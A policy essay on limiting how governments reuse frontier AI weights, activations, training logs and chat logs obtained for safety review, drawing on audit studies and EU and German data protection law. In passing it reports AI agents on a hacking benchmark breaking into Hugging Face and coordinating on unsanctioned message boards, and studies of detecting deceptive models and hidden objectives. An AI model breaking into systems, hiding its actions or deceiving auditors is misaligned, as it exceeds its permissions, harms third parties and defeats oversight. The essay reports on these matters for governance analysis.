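# Purpose limitation for government access to frontier AI models and their logs

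## What might a government reviewer receive, and what else could it be used for?

Purpose limitation is a rule that information obtained for one stated purpose may not be used for another, even by people entitled to see it. The rule comes from data protection law, where it covers personal records such as bank files. Reuse of information is now also a problem with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Government bodies in the United States, Britain, Singapore and elsewhere test AI models, in part for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A thorough test can require material that the companies keep secret, and that material has many uses besides safety.

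*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty things an outside auditor might want from a company, including board minutes and casual conversations with staff. Most problems with secondary use (any use of information for a purpose other than the one for which the holder obtained it) come from four kinds of material. For each kind, the table gives the safety question it helps to answer and covers three other uses that might tempt a government: surveillance, industrial policy (helping favoured companies) and security operations, both military and intelligence.

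| Material | Safety question | Surveillance | Industrial policy | Security operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What can the model do with its safeguards gone? | Sifting other data about people | A finished model for a favoured company | Running the model with no refusals and no developer watching |
| Activations | Does the model hide what it knows? | Slight, unless the inputs are real users' chats | Clues for rebuilding the model | Clues for switching off refusals |
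| Training logs | What did the company train, and on what? | Slight | Methods a rival could copy | Estimates of what a company or country can build |
| Usage data | What do people attempt, and do the safeguards stop them? | Identifying people and what they asked | Customers' plans | Leads on targets and sources |

### Four kinds of material

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model to the public in June 2026. The model has safeguards against some dangerous requests, but according to *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if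 those safeguards resist clever prompting. A safety reviewer wants to know what a thief or a determined user could do with the model without its safeguards. An intelligence service could use the same weights to run a hacking assistant that never refuses, without the developer seeing its requests.

The service may not even need the weights, because typing questions into a model with reduced safeguards is enough to misuse it. When announcing new testing agreements in May, NIST (2026) reported that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to help with a cyberattack.

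Rules about personal data mostly don't cover this kind of reuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric disorders from patients' voices and then sells it to an insurer, which runs it on applicants' phone calls. If the model contains only anonymous data, European data protection law does not stop the sale. They propose that a model be trained, used or transferred only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. That works for a hospital model with one narrow job, but a frontier model has many uses, so a limit on a government reviewer would have to be based on the reason for the handover instead.

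Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while processing a particular input. A reviewer might ask a model whether it sabotaged a task, record the thousands of numbers one layer produces as it answers, and run a small classifier over them to see whether the model internally represents its answer as false. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning alone had missed. They also warn that activations, together with gradients (the signals that show how to adjust the weights), help an evaluator reverse-engineer the model and in some cases perhaps recover weights. A reviewer might therefore be able to reconstruct part of a model without ever receiving a copy of it.

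Training logs record the data, settings, compute and intermediate results from training a model. One entry might show how many chips a run was using on a given day, what share of the training text was computer code, and how the half-finished model scored on a biology test. For a safety reviewer, these logs may be most valuable as evidence of a model that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues describe comparing the compute a company declares with the compute in its records, since a gap may point to a hidden training run.

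The same logs would interest a company's competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that a detailed account of how a company selects and filters its data reveals methods that competitors could copy. Some governments have a stake in those competitors, or may soon. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that President Trump has looked favourably on government shareholdings in American AI companies. It also reports that the European Commission, whose AI Office can require access to models, has announced a package to promote European AI. Both give governments a motive to pass a company's secrets to its competitors, though neither shows that anyone has done so.

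Usage data are records of what users asked a model, what it answered and what it did for them, along with account details. WildChat, a research collection, holds nearly 3.2 million conversations with OpenAI's models. When the model acts as an agent, the records can also cover its actions and the software tools it called, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes traces of both. Reviewers want these records because they show what people actually try to do, which laboratory tests can only approximate.

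Removing names does not make such records anonymous. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to identify users in WildChat and SWE-Chat, a smaller set of conversations between programmers and coding agents, after filters had removed personal details from both. They treated the users behind the older conversations as known, then tried to match the newest quarter of conversations to them by similarity of content. With a threshold that wrongly matched at most 10% of strangers, they linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of WildChat users. Rewriting the text to disguise its author did little to prevent matches.

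The higher figure is based on only about 30 people, and the method needs earlier chats from users whose identities are known, which a developer has but a reviewing agency may lack. But *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need such chats. The researchers gave an AI agent full internet access. Starting only from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, it identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's research interviews with high precision, work that would have taken a human investigator hours.

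### Ways of giving access

Under the narrowest arrangement, black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. White-box access means access to the weights or activations. An interface can provide some of this too, by returning internal values without releasing the weights. Definitions of "grey-box access", which falls between the two, vary. Charnock and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for logs and prompts with no internals. A reviewer granted "grey-box access" by law could therefore receive quite different material depending on which definition the law adopted.

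Reviewers can also go to the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest company laptops that record the auditor's activity, and "clean rooms" like those used in mergers, where a separate team studies sensitive documents but takes no part in the decisions those documents might distort.

Remote work in a controlled environment is newer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial in which Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts inside secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware that shield each party's material from the other. The institute could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. NIST's *Announcement* of a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, shows American interest in the same approach. Hiding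 the prompts stops a company from preparing its model for the test, but it could also weaken purpose limitation by preventing the company from seeing a question unrelated to safety.

Finally, the developer can give the agency copies. After that, the developer can't monitor how the agency uses them or cut off access, and only law, contract and the agency's own discipline restrain their use. People disagree about how much of this access a review needs, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more data or computing power can sometimes make up for less access to the model.

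No arrangement can control what reviewers remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An official who moves from a testing centre to an industry ministry could do the same.

### How purpose limitation differs from secrecy

Suppose a safety agency lawfully obtains one week of a chatbot's logs to study dangerous requests, for instance how often people ask for help growing a pathogen and how often the model provides it. An immigration agency then asks for every conversation that mentions an expired visa. Or police searching for one violent suspect make a narrower and more sympathetic request.

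Confidentiality rules limit who may see or disclose information. They might block the handover, but they often contain gateways, which are exceptions that let an authority pass protected information to a named recipient for a named purpose. If a gateway covers the immigration agency, the handover breaches no duty of secrecy, and both agencies can still keep the logs from the public. The safety agency could also run the visa search itself, without showing the logs to anyone new. Access controls, the locks and passwords that restrict who can open a file, would not stop that search because the analyst has a valid login. Data minimisation, the rule against collecting more than the purpose requires, may explain why the agency holds a week of logs rather than a year, and may have led to the removal of account names, but the analyst can still search what remains.

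A purpose limit that allows reviewers to use logs only for studying dangerous requests forbids searching them for people with expired visas. To offer much protection, the limit must also cover derivative use, which means using protected information merely as a lead. For example, an analyst might phone the immigration agency with an address found in the logs, without handing over the logs themselves.

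Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets out purpose limitation, data minimisation and confidentiality in separate paragraphs. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* illustrates purpose limitation with the example of a bank. The bank may use a customer's data to see whether the customer qualifies for a better loan, but it may not share the data with insurance firms unless the customer explicitly consents.

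*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides purpose limitation into a duty to specify the purpose at the start and a duty to avoid later uses incompatible with it. How broadly the purpose is specified affects which later uses count as incompatible. The American testing centre, formerly CAISI, has a wide brief under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests models for cyber and biological dangers, assesses the state of international AI competition, and coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. A developer might regard a report on its competitive position as secondary use, while the centre could reply that such reports are part of its job. A use bar, a clause that forbids named secondary uses such as immigration enforcement, avoids that argument but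 does not cover uses its drafters failed to name.

The immigration agency would be skipping the ordinary route to a user's chats. Under its policy, OpenAI discloses user data to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). In the second half of 2025, it received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data on 84 accounts in response. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests for the following six months. Anthropic, which counts prompts and responses as content, received two in late 2025. These requests are few and mostly target one or two accounts at a time, whereas a week of complete logs would cover everyone who used the service that week.

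The request is plausible. In EPIC's news item *WIRED* (2026), Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the American privacy group, says the Trump administration is trying to combine data that agencies collected for other purposes and use it for immigration enforcement.

### Two opposed worries

One worry is that developers will cite the risk of misuse to avoid review. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes AI firms as reluctant to grant access to their models, and RUSI reports that they are hesitant about the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A company that fears a fine would rather say it is protecting its users' privacy. That argument is also a little selective, since AI companies themselves use conversations to train models, study customers and target advertising, as Pham and colleagues point out. Charnock and colleagues also judge that safeguards from other industries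 can probably address the security risks of deeper access.

That last argument is weaker against a government than it looks. Most of the safeguards they list, such as non-disclosure agreements, escorts and expiring accounts, prevent leaks, but an agency can put information to a new use without leaking it. Brundage and colleagues come closer to addressing this when they ask for agreements that specify "permitted uses" as well as what auditors may examine.

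The opposite worry is that governments will invoke safety to gain power. RUSI recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security and a disputed security flaw. The company suspended access for every customer. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary government preview of new models before release, with a classified threshold for which models it covers. Anthropic had already clashed with the Defense Department over the use of models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had been officially designated a supply-chain risk. RUSI accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons to inspect models, and objects mainly to criteria that outsiders cannot see. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors to direct government audits partly because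 spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

A developer that expects an agency to reuse its logs for other purposes has a respectable reason to withhold them. If the agency expects the developer to make excuses, it will want its own copies, which are the easiest to reuse and so give the developer more reason for suspicion. A purpose limit could remove the developer's excuse, but only if the developer and its users could tell whether the agency was complying.

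## How much access does a safety review need?

An agency can keep to a purpose limit more easily when it holds little that it doesn't need, and how much it needs depends on what it is trying to find out. A reviewer can test whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen by asking it many times in many wordings, but may have to examine the model's internal workings to tell whether it is lying.

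In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho simulated three kinds of audit to measure such differences. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor and answer the audit question from the information it received. They varied the probe's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

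| Audit question | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: how far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Manipulation: did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
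| Lies: is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200–30,000 |

Hidden layers are the stages between a network's input and its output, and a probe that can see one reads its activations.

### What the simulated audits found

Access to the model's internals hardly mattered for measuring fairness. It cut the average error in the estimated gap, which can range from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.03. Enlarging the probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes. This is roughly what one would expect, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor who can see outputs mainly needs enough of them.

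In the manipulation test, the developer is dishonest. When the auditor asks how the model treats one input, the developer reports the model's answer to another, chosen because it gives the opposite result with similar confidence. A lender could do this to make a rejected applicant look approved. The detection score is the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made and however large it was. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output a further 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With access to all of these, the average was about 0.69, though this includes some very small budgets.

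The lie-detection test used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public. In each transcript, the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. On the same scoring scale, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, and about 0.06 when it did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

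The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. So an auditor whom the company refuses access to the model's internals could do almost as well with thirty times as many transcripts. The best scores, around 0.98, required both many transcripts and access to hidden layers. In the manipulation test, however, auditors with the lowest level of access saw only the model's predictions, and no number of predictions made up for not seeing the raw score.

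Requesting additional queries instead of a trade secret can replace one risk of secondary use with another. Queries written by the auditor reveal little about anyone, but if they come from customers' chats, the agency is collecting personal conversations. The access needed also depends on the question. One layer near the output was enough for most of the gain in lie detection, so demanding the whole model would have been excessive for that purpose. The manipulation test also used the layer at the input end, so an agency has to settle its question before it can say what access it needs.

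### How far the results carry

I would be wrong to treat these figures as a tariff for frontier reviews.

The classifiers in the first two tests take five numbers as input and have a few dozen neurons. The language models are larger, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on one task with benchmark data, and some of the charts show the best of 64 runs. The study did not test access beyond hidden layers, so it has no results for weights or training data. The probes are also a weak substitute for a real auditor, and the researchers describe the probes' scores as a lower bound on what someone with the same resources could do.

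More worryingly, the lie detectors mostly learned one type of lie. With full access and all the transcripts, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. In one new setting, where a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding transcripts often made the detectors slightly worse on new types. A safety reviewer usually wants to find deception that nobody has catalogued, and neither deeper access nor more data produced a detector that could do this reliably.

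Weights and training data may matter more when auditors don't know what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with a model that had a hidden objective. Auditors with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to the interface did not. This is probably the best-known evidence for deep access, but it doesn't show whether the successful auditors needed the weights, the data or both. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark in which deception detectors that read a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that read its text.

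### Proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- **AL2** adds a partial view of the internals and substantial information, for models with a significant jump in capability.
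- **AL3** is white-box access, including the ability to train the model further, with comprehensive information. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result.

They match these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Even AL3 can be granted without handing over a copy of the weights.

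Time is a separate part of access, and it may be the scarcest resource. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. A longer visit lets evaluators fix and rerun their tests without taking away more material, so a government worried about purpose limits could reasonably ask for more time before asking for more files.

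Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1, the peak of current practice, is their baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, relies less on what the company says, and looks at the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An agency that demands everything to prove that a company is honest would therefore be collecting material it can't yet use for that purpose.

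### What outside assessors get now

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry into the incident. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the breach extended.

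The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, a dump of the message board the agents had used, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. From these, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had shared the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Logs therefore helped them reconstruct much of the incident without access to the model. The logs came from OpenAI's own test runs, which raise far fewer privacy problems than customers' chats.

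Two details complicate the case for requesting little access. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided a much broader set, which METR believes greatly strengthened the report. A rule limiting the investigators to the first set would have produced a worse investigation. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the team used roughly $400,000 of free model credits to analyse them. To do this properly, they needed to use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards against hacking requests, a more dangerous tool than the public could use.

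OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them to be published, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

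Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive employee-like access, which the company compares to stationing examiners inside a bank. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes the results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them.

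It is unclear how narrow a safety review's access can be. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. For this work, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose when they rested on redacted material.

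In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access" and the right to explain publicly what limited their work.

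Critics think this is too little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it breaks the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors. Apollo had argued for employee-equivalent access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It reasoned that testing only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here because it wanted the job, but the timing supports its argument, since OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May.

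A scoped pilot is closer to data minimisation than giving reviewers an employee's login. But the company under review helps set the scope, and it may exclude embarrassing questions as readily as irrelevant ones.

### Can private assessors stand between the model and the state?

If private assessors see the raw material and the government sees only their findings, an immigration or intelligence agency has much less to reuse. The Hugging Face investigation shows that this can work, since anyone in government can read what the agents did without holding the 1,300 transcripts.

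The arrangement works less well when a government has to act on the findings. An official deciding whether to stop a release would want to check the evidence, and the public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic omits most of the best evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let some regulators see full, unredacted audit reports. That seems sensible, but it would give the state sensitive material, so there would need to be a limit on how officials may use the reports. Some tests also depend on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which most private assessors lack.

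Private assessors also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for this work, though it accepts free use of their models. Its Hugging Face report acknowledges that the authors worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Still, a government has reason to want some power of its own to inspect, if only in case a company stops inviting anyone.

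A contract between a developer and an assessor does not override a government's lawful demand for documents. If the assessor keeps copies of logs, officials can seek them from the assessor as well as the developer, and the assessor may have fewer lawyers to respond. METR's staff at Anthropic work on the company's own equipment, which should leave METR with less to hand over.

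## What does data protection law require when personal data moves to a new purpose?

Once officials have a week of chat logs from the developer or an assessor, data protection law is the first law that might stop them from using the logs for another purpose. The European Union has a general rule on changes of purpose, while the United States has several narrower rules that give officials more freedom to reuse data.

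### The European compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from further processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The rule binds companies and most public bodies. A new purpose may be compatible if it is close enough to the old one. Scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the organisation adds safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. An agency that obtained logs to study requests about pathogens could therefore probably reuse them to study requests about cyberattacks, if the second study is genuine research.

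For most other purposes, the organisation needs people's consent, a law that authorises the new use, or a favourable result from the five-factor test in Article 6(4), as Bird & Bird's *Lawfulness of processing and further processing* explains. The table applies the five factors to the two requests for the safety agency's logs, one for the immigration agency's visa search and one for the police search for a single violent suspect.

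| Factor | Visa search | Search for one suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | None | Weak, unless the suspect asked the chatbot about the attack |
| Context, including what people could expect | Users wanted answers, and few would expect an immigration check | Users may expect police to obtain a suspect's chats, though from the company |
| Nature of the data | Chats can reveal nationality, religion and health | The same, but for one person if the search is narrow |
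| Consequences | Detention or deportation, or suspicion of someone who asked for a friend | Arrest, or a false match |
| Safeguards | Removing names would defeat the search | A court order, and deletion of everyone else's results |

The visa search fails on almost every factor. The police request does better, but catching a suspect is still a very different purpose from studying a chatbot's safety, and the police would be wiser to rely on a law. Article 6(4) assigns no weights to the factors, and the organisation initially applies the test to itself, which favours an organisation that wants to use the data. Passing the test may also not be enough to justify the new use. *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a legal guide by Thomas Helbing, describes the article as a compatibility test, not a ground for processing.

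Giving the chats to a safety agency is already a change of purpose, because the developer collected them to run a chatbot. The law that orders the handover has to justify that change.

Article 23 sets limits on such laws. They must serve a listed aim, such as national security, defence, fighting crime, important economic interests such as taxation, or some kinds of official inspection. They must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and must specify matters such as the purposes, the kinds of data and the safeguards against abuse. A parliament can therefore pass a law that lets a safety agency share data with the police, but courts can strike it down. A law that allowed the sharing of one suspect's chats, if a judge approved, would probably survive, but it is hard to see how sharing everybody's chats to find people with expired visas could be proportionate.

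The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, leave more room for reporting crimes. Under Recital 50, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, an organisation has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. This helps a company that notices a user planning an attack much more than it helps a safety agency, because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when performing their official tasks, and the agency will usually owe a duty of secrecy as well.

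### Police, EU institutions and intelligence services

When police process data to prevent or investigate crimes, Directive (EU) 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR. It also has a purpose limitation rule, but makes it easier to move data from one law-enforcement purpose to another. The police need legal authority for the new purpose, and the use must be necessary and proportionate, but they don't have to weigh the GDPR's five factors. If detectives lawfully obtain a suspect's chats in a murder case and find signs of drug dealing, they can usually use the chats to investigate that too. Moving the chats outside law enforcement, for example to a welfare office, requires a law that authorises it. Most deportations are administrative matters, so an immigration office normally stays under the GDPR.

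Neither law applies to the European Commission. Its AI Office, which can demand information about general-purpose models, must follow EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), the data protection law for EU institutions. Article 6, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 6 Processing for another compatible purpose*, contains much the same compatibility test as the GDPR, but only consent or Union law can replace the test. Under the GDPR, a member state's law can also replace it. A national statute that gave an immigration ministry access to chat logs would therefore not be enough to let the AI Office skip the test. The ministry would also have to show that it needed the data for a public task.

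If the logs reached Europol, the EU's police agency, a chapter on police data would apply instead. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2026) would extend this chapter to the European Public Prosecutor's Office and let the EU's data protection supervisor fine agencies that mishandle police data. It would not change the compatibility test in Article 6. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a confidentiality rule that protects companies as well as people.

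National security is the largest exception. The EU treaties leave it to each member state, so neither the GDPR nor the law-enforcement directive governs what a national intelligence service does with data it already holds. In 2020, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state orders communications companies to hand data to its intelligence services, and the same reasoning should apply to an order to a chatbot company. A civilian safety agency should likewise have to justify giving data to an intelligence service. Once the service has the data, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights restrict its use.

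### The German test: could the authority have collected this itself?

Germany's constitution fills part of this gap. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) reviewed the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, which include bugging homes and hacking into computers, and set a test for passing the resulting data to another authority. Under this test, called hypothetical re-collection, the new use must protect interests important enough, or help detect crimes serious enough, that the constitution would allow the receiving authority to collect the data afresh by comparably intrusive means.

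The court treated further use within the original purpose more leniently. The same authority, doing the same job to protect the same interests, may use what it has learned merely as a lead in a new inquiry. If the purpose changes, the new purpose must be important enough and the data must offer a specific starting point for investigation. The authority usually doesn't have to show a concrete danger, as it would if it were collecting the data for the first time. For data from bugged homes and hacked computers, however, it must show such a danger again for each new use.

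Suppose a German safety agency held the week of logs. The court designed the test for covert surveillance rather than company inspections, but everyone's private conversations are sensitive enough that a similar test should apply. The immigration office could hardly order a chatbot company to hand over all its users' chats for a week to find people with expired visas, since nearly all of those users would be under no suspicion. It should therefore not get the chats from the safety agency either. In a serious case, police could obtain a known suspect's chats with a judge's order, so the agency could probably pass those chats on to them. Searching everyone's logs to identify a suspect would be harder to justify.

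In its *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* order, the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) applied the test to data sharing between police and intelligence services. It also held that data-mining a joint database is a further intrusion, which the law may allow only to protect particularly weighty interests. This matters for chat logs because an AI system can read a week of conversations and sort the users by any trait an official names.

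For a safety agency, the German test of hypothetical re-collection is probably more useful than the compatibility test, which protects what people expected when they typed. The agency can demand so much data only because its purpose is narrow, and authorities with weaker powers have a reason to get data through it that they couldn't demand themselves. The German test prevents this by allowing a new use only if the constitution would let the data be collected again for that purpose. Because the court measures new uses against the constitution, parliament can't remove this protection just by giving the immigration office a wider power to demand chats.

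A judge of the Federal Constitutional Court criticized this test in a separate opinion on the 2016 judgment, objecting that lawfully collected data could be reused only to protect interests at least as important as the original ones. The objection has some merit, because the state already has the data, and an agency that finds evidence of a burglary but can't report it will look foolish to the victim. But each new authority that reads someone's chats can take new actions against that person, so sharing the data can cause further harm.

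Legislators have found the test hard to write into law. Germany rewrote its federal police statute in 2017, partly to comply with the 2016 judgment. In October 2024, the Federal Constitutional Court found parts of the new statute unconstitutional too, including a rule on keeping personal data in police databases (*Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection*, 2024).

### When do logs and weights count as personal data?

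These rules apply only to personal data, so an agency could try to avoid them by taking logs without names or by arguing that a model's weights contain no personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, the same nameless records can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on whether the holder has means, including legal powers, that it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Logs might therefore be anonymous for a safety agency that has no way to trace users, but they would be personal data for police who can order the developer to name an account holder.

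Under the EDPB guidelines, if an agency is reasonably likely to pass its logs to someone who can identify the users, the logs are personal data for that transfer and indirectly for the agency too. An agency that shares its logs more readily therefore has a weaker case for calling them anonymous. The EDPB also warns against assuming that an organisation won't identify people because it has no motive to.

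A ban on identifying users can help make logs anonymous. The EDPB gives weight to a ban in law, unless there is evidence that nobody enforces it or that people have broken it in comparable situations. A promise in a contract doesn't count as a legal ban and can only supplement technical measures, since the parties may revise or ignore it. This matters for testing agreements between developers and governments, which are often voluntary. An effective ban can take the logs outside the GDPR and its purpose limit, so the agency could then analyse them for any purpose that doesn't involve identifying people.

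The EU is negotiating the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but final talks had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position.

Weights are a harder case because a model doesn't store its training text as a list of records. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that language models hold no personal data (Hamburg DPA, 2024). Its paper starts from the way these models break text into tokens, chunks that are usually smaller than a word. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the argument that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association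 to individuals". On this view, merely storing a model isn't processing personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HbmBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* notes that people can still request information, correction or deletion for an AI system's inputs and outputs.

Five months later, the EDPB disagreed in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepts that a model may be anonymous, but only if someone is very unlikely to be able to extract personal data about the people in the training set, and queries are very unlikely to produce such data, even by accident. Authorities have to check this model by model. A model that encodes personal data as statistical relationships is still not anonymous if someone can extract the data. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one trained on a person's recordings to imitate that person's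 voice.

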